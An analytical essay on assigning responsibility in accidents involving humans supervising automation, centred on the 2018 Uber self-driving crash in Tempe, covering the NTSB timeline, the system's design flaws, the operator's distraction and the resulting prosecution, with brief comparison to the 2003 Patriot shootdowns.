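# Reconstructing responsibility in supervisory-control accidents: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

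## Supervising an automated system, and the question of who could have prevented the harm

A responsibility reconstruction analyzes what each party to an accident could have known and done to prevent it. The method suits accidents in which a person was supervising an automated system. In these accidents, the person nearest to the harm usually had some way to stop it, but it is often unclear whether that person could tell that they needed to act.

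On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted the car with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software driving it. The ATG employee supervising from the driver's seat was looking down toward her phone until about a second before the impact. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company, as Porter, Ryan and colleagues note in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023). In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US crews operating Patriot air-defense missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen on their own side. No member of the Patriot crews is known to have been prosecuted.

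The contrast does not show that either outcome was unjust, because different law governs a driver in Arizona and a soldier in a war, and the operator in Tempe was streaming a television show. But a fair comparison requires asking the same questions about both cases.

### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, automation performs a task while a human monitors it and can intervene. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff. As Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a boss gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Their strict definition requires the computer to act on new information through its own sensors and effectors, with only blanket authorization from the human. Their broad definition also includes computers that only digest data for a display, or that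 translate a command into detailed control actions without immediate feedback.

Uber's test car fits the strict definition, since the ADS steered and braked using its own radar, cameras and lidar (laser ranging). For Patriot, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) treat air-defense crews in general as supervisory controllers in *The Human Side of Automation*, a paper for the US Army Research Laboratory. Earlier crews worked a weapon against one threat at a time, whereas newer crews manage a pool of resources through a computer.

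Sheridan's *Automation*, a short undated essay, divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. An operator in an emergency has time only to monitor, diagnose and intervene, so a reconstruction of her conduct depends mainly on how she did those three tasks. Other people may do most of the planning, programming and learning. In Tempe, ATG mapped the routes and designed the software long before the operator started her shift, and her part in the learning was to tag odd events on a tablet.

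Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button. Watching the doorway is monitoring, and pressing the button is intervening. In between, the operator diagnoses that the doors are about to close on someone. This diagnosis takes so little effort that it is easy to overlook, but in larger systems it can be the hard part. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter on supervisory control, likewise holds that the operator has to estimate the system's state before deciding whether to intervene.

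That estimate depends heavily on what the designers chose to show. Sheridan and Hennessy argue that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex system at once, so the system should ideally alert her to conditions that may need her attention. The main record of the Uber crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). When Uber's ADS detected an emergency, it withheld hard braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take over. ATG called this action suppression. The ADS fell short of Sheridan and Hennessy's standard because it gave the operator no signal when that second began.

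How control is shared also affects what happens when the operator does nothing. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan published in 1992. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves, so doing nothing stops the action. At level six, the computer goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time, so doing nothing allows it. Operators can also move between modes. Hawley and colleagues describe a Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic for a ballistic-missile engagement as trading control to the computer. A reconstruction therefore has to look at the choice of mode as well as the final seconds.

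### Four senses of "responsible"

People who disagree about who was responsible for a death are sometimes answering different questions. Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses of "responsibility", adapting a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. ATG's procedures required the operator in Tempe to monitor the road and the ADS, to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake pedal, and to take control in an emergency. Porter and colleagues suggest checking whether a role is clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The operator's role arguably failed the last check, because ATG had recently gone from two operators per car to one, and the remaining operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

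Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, under which something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. ATG's decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking while the ADS was driving is a plausible candidate. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

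Legal liability means being open to punishment or a claim for compensation. The Tempe operator, for example, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. Criminal liability normally requires a prohibited act and a state of mind such as intention, recklessness or knowledge. A civil claim for negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty.

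Moral responsibility is the sense closest to blame, and Porter and colleagues divide it further into attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to someone if it came from her own voluntary agency, so that it makes sense to ask for her reasons. She is accountable for it if she deserves resentment, punishment or a demand for an apology. It is plainly reasonable to ask the operator why she was streaming a show. Whether she deserved to be the only person punished is a question about accountability. Porter and colleagues say that she was certainly negligent, but that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures.

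The senses of responsibility are loosely connected. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for both legal liability and moral attributability, but sufficient for neither. In a companion paper, *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) allow an exception for legal liability, since a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The usual example is an employer's liability for an employee's wrong.

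### Control and knowledge

A person who causes a harm is to blame for it only if two conditions are met. The control condition is that the person could in practice have done otherwise, which someone acting under duress or with no time left to react could not. The knowledge condition is that the person was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. Porter and colleagues require both for moral attributability. For accountability, they also require that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect. They accept that whether someone meets these requirements will often be a matter of degree.

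Whether an operator meets either condition depends on the moment at which it is applied. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator in Tempe would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash. The actual operator looked up about one second before impact, too late to avoid the collision, so she fails the control condition at that moment. A few seconds earlier she satisfies it, but she was looking at her phone and did not know that anyone was in the road. Much of the argument about her blame is about which moment to consider and whether she was responsible for her ignorance at that moment.

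### Why a cause is not yet a verdict

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her. It listed ATG's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the slackening of attention that reliable automation tends to produce) as contributing factors. It then listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona transportation department's thin oversight of testing. The order of the list is not necessarily a ranking of guilt.

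The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and its regulations define an investigation as a fact-finding proceeding with "no adverse parties." Federal law also keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. In the Tempe case, the investigators were looking for things that someone could change before the next crash. They addressed six recommendations to the federal highway safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and ATG. None concerned the operator personally, although the NTSB found that her inattention was the probable cause.

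The central finding about the operator is also conditional, that she would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact if she had been attentive. We can learn a good deal from this about her control over the outcome, but it does not settle how far anyone could expect her to stay attentive. In the same analysis, the NTSB described humans as very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

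Some safety bodies avoid the word "cause" because it so easily leads people to assign blame. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that investigators of patient-safety incidents should not use the word. Porter and colleagues would rather keep it and remember that causation is only one of the conditions for blame. That seems right, since an investigation that is not allowed to name causes will have trouble preventing further incidents.

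### A guard, a button and a blank screen

Someone can have the power to prevent a harm without knowing when to use it. In an invented example, a guard in a control room has one screen, which shows a heavy fire door in a tunnel, and one button, which stops the door from closing automatically. On some nights a worker is standing under the door, and it will crush her unless the guard presses the button. On other nights there is a fire on the far side, and pressing the button will let through smoke that kills the people on the near side. When the screen works, the guard can easily see whether to press the button.

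Now suppose the screen goes blank just as the door starts to move. On either night, the guard could still save everyone by pressing if there is a worker or not pressing if there is a fire. But he cannot tell which night it is, and no single rule works on both. If someone dies, an investigator with the full recording can truthfully report that the guard could have taken the right action, even though he had no way of telling which action it was.

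Small changes to the story change the verdict. If there are never any fires, pressing does no harm, so the guard should press whenever the screen goes blank, and not knowing whether a worker is there no longer excuses him for failing to. The two historical cases differ in roughly this way. Braking a car unnecessarily usually does little harm, though it carries some risk. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving ATG's test cars in autonomous mode, the NTSB counted 25 in which another vehicle hit the test car from behind. If a missile crew holds fire against a real missile, the people it is there to protect may die.

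In another version of the case, the fires remain and the screen works, but the guard turns his chair around to watch a film. When the door moves, he knows no more than he did with the blank screen. But earlier he could have kept watching, and he knew that watching was how he would find out what to do. In the blank-screen case, whoever installed a screen that can go blank without sounding an alarm also had an earlier chance to act differently.

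Knowing how to prevent a harm is more demanding than foreseeing it. Porter and colleagues' condition requires reasonable foresight of the consequences. To know how to prevent the harm, the guard needs one plan that he can carry out with the information he has and that works in every situation he cannot rule out. The guard with the blank screen can foresee that someone may die and still not know how to prevent it. A person can therefore lack this knowledge and remain open to blame, for instance for having put herself in that position.

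### From the record to a verdict

Each reconstruction starts from the official record, which establishes what happened at each moment, what each party could observe and which actions were open to them. It then turns that timeline into a model, which consists of a set of situations that might have been the real one, a list of which situations each party could not tell apart, and an exact definition of the harm. The model is used to test, for each party at each moment, whether some available action would have prevented the harm and whether that party knew which one. Finally, the results are compared with the blame that courts, investigators and military authorities assigned. A mismatch is a reason to re-examine both the blame and the model, because a model that omits something an operator could see will understate her responsibility.

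Others have published causal and role models of the Tempe crash, including a role model by Ryan and colleagues. No one appears to have published an analysis of either Tempe or the Patriot shootdowns in a logic of ability and knowledge. The verdicts that those tests give in later sections are therefore original, and no court, investigator or earlier author has endorsed them. They rest on published definitions applied to official records, and a reader who rejects a modeling choice may reasonably reject the verdict that depends on it.

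## The Tempe crash, second by second

Just before 10 p.m., Elaine Herzberg was walking across the northbound side of North Mill Avenue, from the median toward the right-hand curb, with a bicycle at her left side. The road was dry, the speed limit was 45 mph, and five of the six nearby street lights were working when the police arrived. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. Signs on the median told pedestrians to use a crosswalk, but the median had an X-shaped stretch of brick that looked like a path.

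Uber's test car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. ATG's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

Most of the evidence about the final seconds came from Uber. At the NTSB's request, ATG supplied the ADS data and a playback of the sensor readings, and investigators built a timeline from them. The car's speed and movement in the timeline matched the data from Volvo's own recorders, but investigators could not use those recorders to check how the ADS had classified Herzberg. The times for the operator's gaze come from a cabin camera. The NTSB gives them only to about the nearest second, so the last two columns of the table line up approximately.

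### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | What the ADS registered and did | Where the operator was looking |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing detected yet; car traveling at 44 mph | Looks down toward the bottom of the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; class: vehicle, not on the car's path | Down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; class: "other", standing still | Down |
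| 4.2 | Class: vehicle, standing still | Down |
| 3.9 | Class: vehicle, traveling along the left lane; car leaves the curve, 243 feet from the point of impact | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Class switches several times between vehicle and "other"; prediction switches between standing still and traveling along the left lane | Down |
| 2.6 | Class: bicycle, standing still | Down |
| 2.5 | Class: bicycle, traveling along the left lane | Down |
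| 1.5 | Class: "other", standing still, partly in the car's lane; ADS plans to steer around her to the right | Down |
| 1.2 | Class: bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible; action suppression begins, with no alert | Down |
| About 1 | Action suppression continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Action suppression ends; alert sounds; ADS plans a gradual slowdown | Road |
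| 0.02 | ADS disengages as the operator takes the wheel; car traveling at 39 mph | Road; steers left |
| 0 | Impact | Road |

The car slowed from almost 45 mph to 39 mph before the impact because the ADS had planned a right turn at the next intersection, not because it was reacting to Herzberg. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

In *Death By Uber 1*, a human-factors critique of the investigations, Green estimates that Herzberg walked about 35 feet between detection and impact. That is roughly 6.3 feet per second, which he puts at the high end of normal walking speed. In the dash-camera video, she looks over her right shoulder toward the car about a second before the collision.

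### Why the ADS never predicted her path

The ADS had more than five seconds of readings on a person walking steadily across the road, but it failed to predict her path, largely because of how it handled changes in her classification.

The ADS classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions, called the tracking history, and a goal that depended on its class. The usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the ADS assumed it would stay where it was.

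According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the factual reports behind its final report, the ADS stopped using an object's tracking history when the object's class changed. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the ADS had to fall back on the goal for the new class or assume that the object was stationary. The ADS switched Herzberg's class between vehicle and "other" several times, then changed it to bicycle, "other" and bicycle again. After most of these changes, it treated her as a new, stationary object a few feet farther across the road than before.

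When the classification stayed the same long enough, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the ADS used some tracking history and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car, as vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually do. This prediction was also wrong, and it placed her outside the car's path. The ADS detected the emergency at 1.2 seconds because she was already in the car's lane, but it still had not identified that she was crossing.

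Classifying her correctly might not have been enough either, because the ADS did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could have used her observed velocity to predict that she would cross, but only if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian.

ATG knew that people crossed in the middle of the block. It trained its operators to watch for them, partly with motorized dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB they routinely encountered jaywalkers during testing. The software could not reliably handle this common hazard, so in practice the company left it to the operator. That may be acceptable for a system under development, but it makes everything that keeps the operator attentive much more important.

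### Action suppression and the missing alert

ATG defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 meters per second squared (0.71 g) or jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 meters per second cubed. During the one second of action suppression that followed, the ADS checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, unless the operator took over first. ATG told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms causing unnecessary extreme maneuvers.

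If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the ADS braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe, even though the car could have braked at about 0.92 g on that road, according to the Tempe police.

Without the action suppression delay but with the same braking limits, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, though at a lower speed. The ADS recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and at the jerk limit, going from no braking to the maximum takes 1.4 seconds. Gentle braking would have been enough during the preceding 4.4 seconds, when the ADS was already detecting her.

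No alert sounded when action suppression began because ATG had tied the alert to the gradual slowdown that followed. The operator was supposed to recognize the hazard herself. ATG's stated worry was unnecessary maneuvers, but an ADS that often detected nonexistent hazards would presumably have produced many false warnings too. That is a plausible reason for the design, though ATG did not give it.

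In May 2018, KQED reported the NTSB's preliminary findings that Uber's cars had no emergency braking under computer control and that the system was not designed to alert the driver. The final report describes a system that could brake in some emergencies and did sound an alert, but only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come only about 0.2 seconds before the operator looked up anyway. Earlier in the trip, she took manual control 3 seconds after the ADS warned her that it was disengaging. That situation may have been less urgent, so it is a weak guide to how fast she could react. Still, a useful warning would have had to come well before the ADS detected the emergency.

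### Where the operator was looking

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. The operator spent 34 percent of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down toward the bottom of the center console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same section of Mill Avenue, on the first lap, about 23.5 minutes before the crash.

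In the nearly 3 minutes before the impact, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final glance lasted about 5 seconds, which was long but not unusual for the trip. The car traveled more than 300 feet in that time.

The cabin camera recorded the direction of the operator's gaze but did not show what was in the console. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. In the video, she takes a phone out of a backpack before the drive and puts it at the bottom of the console, below the tablet. The streaming provider's records show that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip.

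The operator gave a different account. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her company phone was on the passenger seat, and she was using the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's log shows she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. According to Green, she also said she was only listening to the show and was monitoring a different phone for messages from managers on the workplace app Slack. He accepts this and describes the monitoring as part of her job.

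The streaming records don't show whether the operator was watching or only listening. The difference matters for blame, because checking work messages is a different kind of lapse from watching television. It doesn't change the timeline, because she was not looking at the road in either case.

### Whether she could have seen Herzberg

Four nights after the crash, the Tempe police tested how far away a driver could see someone in Herzberg's position, at 10 p.m. and under the same lighting. An officer of similar height, in similar dark clothing, stood on the road holding a bicycle while another officer drove the test car toward the site at 5 mph. The driver reported seeing the officer with the bicycle, who was just off the median curb, from 637 feet before the impact site. At 45 mph, a car takes nearly 10 seconds to cover that distance.

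The figure is more an upper limit than an estimate of what a working operator would have noticed. The officer at the wheel was driving very slowly and knew to look for someone. The test also did not reproduce the changing positions of the car and Herzberg. Green considers the police's work on sight distance badly flawed and notes in *Death By Uber Part 2* that the NTSB's reconstruction differs from it.

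The NTSB did its own line-of-sight analysis, using the recorded positions of the car and Herzberg and the height of the driver's seat. It found that nothing blocked the driver's view of Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before impact onward, when she was about 350 feet from the car. This establishes that she was not hidden, but not that a driver would have noticed her.

Herzberg was probably visible earlier than the published footage suggests. In both forward-facing videos, the operator appears to have had little time to react, because Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, starting with her shoes and then the rims of her bicycle's wheels. But the NTSB cautioned that the dash-camera recording was unlikely to match what a person would have seen. Its investigators visited the site at the same hour in the days after the crash and found visibility considerably better than in the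 video.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, based on braking tests of the car at the site and on where drivers normally look. When the radar detected Herzberg, the car was still at the end of a long, shallow curve. Drivers in a curve do not typically scan outside their travel lane, so even an attentive one might have missed her at that point. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car came out of the curve as Herzberg was entering the left through lane, where a driver's normal scanning would cover her.

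The lower end assumes that the operator could first have noticed Herzberg as the car left the curve, while the upper end assumes that she could have noticed her at about the time the radar detected her. In both cases, the operator would have needed time to see Herzberg, understand that she was crossing, and start to act. Two seconds is enough for this, but with little time to spare. The estimate also assumes that the operator would have braked as hard as possible.

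### ATG's choices before the crash

ATG used to put two people in each test car. The one in the driver's seat watched the road and stood ready to take over, while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted unusual events. In September and October 2017, ATG gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. The company told the NTSB that the tablet had made the task simple enough for one person and that the change let it put more cars on the road.

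The operator had first trained for the passenger seat and began working alone on October 25, 2017, less than five months before the crash. The NTSB regarded the second person as someone who could also spot hazards and whose presence reminded the driver to do her job. The operator probably would not have streamed a show for 39 minutes with a colleague beside her.

Green writes that some people at ATG expected a lone driver to become bored and distracted, and that they proposed random checks of the cabin camera. Drawing on a 2022 *Wired* article by Lauren Smiley, he adds that at least one supervisor urged the company to bring back the second person a few days before Herzberg died, after finding that cars with one occupant often returned with damage. If this is right, ATG had a specific internal warning as well as a general awareness that monitoring is dull.

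ATG switched off both Volvo's emergency braking and its forward collision warning, which could also detect pedestrians. ATG and Volvo considered them incompatible with the ADS. Volvo's radars and ATG's used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to determine which command to prioritize if both systems sent one. These problems were real, but ATG and Volvo had solved both by December 2018, when ATG resumed testing. ATG moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority.

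With Volvo's systems off and only one person in the car, a great deal depended on whether that person followed the rules. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* quotes an ATG policy that banned drivers from using a hand-held device while driving a test vehicle. Drivers could use a mounted, hands-free device for official duties such as navigation. Any physical use of a phone while operating a test car was a critical infraction punishable by dismissal. Posters next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the ban. The operator went over the phone policy in her first week of training and signed a general agreement to follow the company's driver policies, but ATG had no record that she had acknowledged the phone policy itself.

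Enforcement was much weaker. ATG had a camera pointed at every operator, but the company told the NTSB that it spot-checked the recordings infrequently, usually after a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed cabin video and found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. It dismissed nine and gave the other nine remedial training, despite its own rule about dismissal.

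Those 18 cases don't give a violation rate, because ATG kept records only of checks that found a violation. The true number of violators could have been much higher. But by the month before the crash, ATG knew from these cases that some of its operators were using their phones at the wheel. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in this crash. Her colleagues had never reported her, and ATG had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

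Nobody at the company worked full time on assessing these risks together. ATG had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. After the crash, ATG put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds.

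### The Volvo and Uber simulations

Two companies simulated how different software would have handled the same encounter. Each had an interest in the result, and each simulation depended on assumptions that favored the software.

Volvo tested whether its factory systems would have prevented the collision if ATG had left them on. Herzberg's exact movements were uncertain, so its engineers used video of the crash to create 20 variations of her walking speed and crossing angle. In each simulation, she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and the driver did nothing. The simulated sensors worked perfectly and detected her as a hazard at 164 feet.

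In the simulation, the collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the original impact, and automatic braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before it. In the 17 variations where the car missed her, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not need to stop. At the walking speed Green estimated, an extra half second would have taken her about 3 feet farther. In the other three variations, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

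These results are at the limit of what Volvo's system could do. According to the NTSB, its pedestrian braking worked at speeds up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph, or 30 mph for a bicyclist. The car was traveling slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, so slowing to below 10 mph would have required a reduction of more than 33 mph. The car's planned slowing for its turn might account for the difference. Even so, real sensors on a dark road might have detected Herzberg later than ideal ones.

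Physical tests give the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, sent the same model of Volvo at the same speed toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. In a European test program, a Volvo sedan with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph, slower than the car in Tempe was going. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. That seems about right, though the simulation leaves out one benefit. A warning at 2.5 seconds would have sounded while the operator was still looking down, about a second and a half before she looked up on her own.

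Uber's simulation used the sensor data from the crash and a version of its software from September 2018, six months later. ATG reported that this version would have correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 meters (290 feet), 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she was crossing into the car's path. It would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and prevented the collision.

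The new software kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. ATG had also removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 meters per second cubed, and allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact. The simulation tested these changes together with other updates, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one change. But with braking starting that early, the car would not have needed an emergency stop, so most of the benefit must have come from recognizing Herzberg and predicting her path.

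If ATG's account of its simulation is accurate, then more than 4 seconds before the crash the car's sensors were already collecting enough information for it to avoid Herzberg. The simulation doesn't show that ATG could have had the revised software on the road in March 2018, because its engineers wrote at least some of the changes after reviewing the crash and then tested the software on the same encounter.

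## How blame for the Tempe death was assigned

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person prosecutors charged over Herzberg's death, and she was convicted more than five years after the crash. In that time the police, two county prosecutors' offices, the NTSB and a grand jury examined the crash, but none of them had the job of dividing the blame between Vasquez and Uber.

### The police finding and the decision not to charge Uber

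Tempe police released a report of more than 300 pages in June 2018. They concluded that the crash was "entirely avoidable" and that Vasquez could face a charge of vehicular manslaughter, according to Claims Journal (2018). Their main evidence was the streaming record for the talent show *The Voice*, which they obtained from Hulu with a search warrant. The local broadcaster KTAR quoted the central finding, that the crash would not have happened if Vasquez had been monitoring the car and the road.

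That finding is probably right, but it covers only one person's contribution. Herzberg might also have lived if ATG had left Volvo's emergency braking on. The police did make at least one criticism of the company, noting that Uber did not tell its test drivers when they needed to take control, Courthouse News reported. They presumably meant that drivers got no timely alert, since ATG did train its operators to take over in an emergency.

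Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter dated March 4, 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) told them, without giving reasons, that her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation." That finding removed the conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County for further review.

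Polk also thought the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately. Nine months after the police called the crash entirely avoidable, she recommended that an expert work out what Vasquez "would or should have seen" from the driver's seat that night, and when. The NTSB answered part of her question later that year in its analysis of sight lines.

Different prosecutors' offices decided whether to charge Uber and Vasquez, so no prosecutor had to explain why the operator's conduct was criminal and the company's was not.

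### The NTSB's findings and the indictment

In November 2019, the NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and several of ATG's failings as contributing factors. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that ATG's inadequate safety culture had contributed to that distraction.

In his own statement, Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash predictable and avoidable. He saw automation complacency in Vasquez, whose earlier trips on the route had gone well, and in ATG's managers, who removed the second person from the car when testing seemed to be going well. But he also wrote that Vasquez knew the company prohibited phone use while the car was moving, so he does not seem to have thought that complacency excused her conduct, even if it helped explain it.

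Green, the human-factors critic, argues on his website Visual Expert that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. The agency's investigators described how badly people monitor automation, then named the monitor's failure as the probable cause. This may not be a contradiction, because a predictable lapse can still be the most direct cause of a crash. Green has a stronger complaint against the police, who he says completely ignored the evidence that people supervising self-driving cars perform worse than ordinary drivers.

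A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide on August 27, 2020, and she pleaded not guilty on September 15, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*. An Associated Press report carried by CKOM gives the same charge and indictment date, citing the county attorney's office.

Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*. They argued that the jurors had not heard critical NTSB findings or been told that an Uber employee had warned the police not to trust the company to be forthcoming. They also objected that prosecutors had let the jurors compare Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car rather than with someone else monitoring an automated one.

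The lawyers' claim in the motion that Vasquez's conduct "barely cracked" the NTSB's top ten concerns is less persuasive. They based it on the finding that an attentive operator could have avoided the crash, which is ninth in a list of 19. But the list is not a ranking, and the second finding is that the emergency services responded promptly. The lawyers' objection about the comparison is more serious because of how Arizona defines the crime.

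### Criminal negligence and recklessness

Negligent homicide means causing someone's death through criminal negligence. Under Arizona's criminal code, a person is criminally negligent if she fails to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk and that failure is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the situation. Ordinary carelessness does not meet this standard, though it can be enough for a civil claim.

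A reckless person is aware of such a risk and consciously disregards it. The disregard must also be a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would do. An operator who never thinks about the danger of looking away from the road might be criminally negligent, while one who knows that looking away could kill someone and does it anyway is reckless. Neither charge requires her to know that a particular pedestrian is in the road.

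The lawyers' objection matters because of the words "in the situation." Comparing Vasquez with a reasonable person supervising an automated car might help her, because supervisors are prone to automation complacency. It might also hurt her, because a reasonable supervisor would know that the car was experimental and that the company was relying on her to catch the car's mistakes. The legal test is what a reasonable person would do, which could be more demanding than what most people in the job did. No trial jury decided the point, because the case ended in a plea.

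### What the guilty plea established

On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offense was an undesignated felony, so it could become a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Morrison, had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame. He said a crash was inevitable once the company had her working alone in the car. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only," to keep her eyes on the road. Watching the road was the most important part of her job, but ATG had also told her to record events on the tablet.

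In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. It is a felony if the risk is of death. Vasquez therefore pleaded guilty to an offense that requires a more blameworthy state of mind than the original charge of negligent homicide. Endangerment is still the lesser offense because it doesn't require anyone to be killed or injured.

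By pleading guilty, Vasquez accepted that she had consciously disregarded a serious risk to someone else, but not that she had caused Herzberg's death. The plea also did not establish what she was looking at, how much of her inattention was due to ATG, or whether anyone else had committed a crime.

The admission of recklessness does not quite fit the NTSB's account of complacency. Someone lulled by dozens of uneventful trips may stop perceiving the risk at all, which seems closer to negligence. But there is evidence that Vasquez was aware of the risk. ATG had trained her to watch for jaywalkers, and she told the NTSB that she routinely encountered them.

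A plea bargain is weak evidence on a question this subtle, since defendants also plead guilty to avoid risking a worse outcome at trial. Vasquez had already spent more than four years in prison for two earlier felonies, NHPR reported, so she had good reason to prefer probation.

### The dispute over the phone

The police and the NTSB concluded that Vasquez was looking at her personal phone. She gave NTSB investigators a different account, and her lawyers later gave a third.

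| | Vasquez's NTSB interview | Police and NTSB conclusion | Defense account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal phone | In her purse | Low in the center console, streaming the show | On the passenger seat, playing the show's audio |
| Work phone | On the passenger seat | Not the source of the distraction | Near her right knee, showing work messages |
| What she was looking at | The tablet | Her personal phone | Her work phone |

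The motion and a later letter contain the fullest statement of the defense account that prosecutors received. In *Demand For Dismissal*, Kratter and Morrison (2022) told the county attorney that Vasquez had only listened to *The Voice*, through the car's Bluetooth connection. They said that Uber authorized this and encouraged operators to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to avoid becoming complacent. They also said that Uber required her to monitor a constant stream of Slack messages from headquarters.

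The lawyers' main physical evidence was the color of the phones. The police had seized two, a work phone in a black case and a personal phone in a metallic gold one. The lawyers wrote that anyone who watched the cabin video carefully could tell them apart. They said the phone near her knee was the black one, and that it did not have the Hulu app.

The lead detective had told the grand jury that Vasquez looked toward her right knee at least 166 times, sometimes smiling or laughing. This is consistent with watching a talent show, but she might also have smiled at a message or at something she heard.

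According to the letter, prosecutors did not rebut the argument about the two phones. They called it an "alternative account" that Vasquez could present at trial and said they had no duty to put every theory that might help her before the grand jury. That may be procedurally correct, but it does not help establish which phone she was looking at.

The NTSB's final report does not resolve the question either. In describing the cabin video, investigators say Vasquez put "a cell phone" in the console before the drive, but in their analysis they call it her personal phone. The lawyers claim that the NTSB relied on the detective's findings and repeated his mistake. The investigators did examine the streaming records independently, but the defense accepts that the show was playing.

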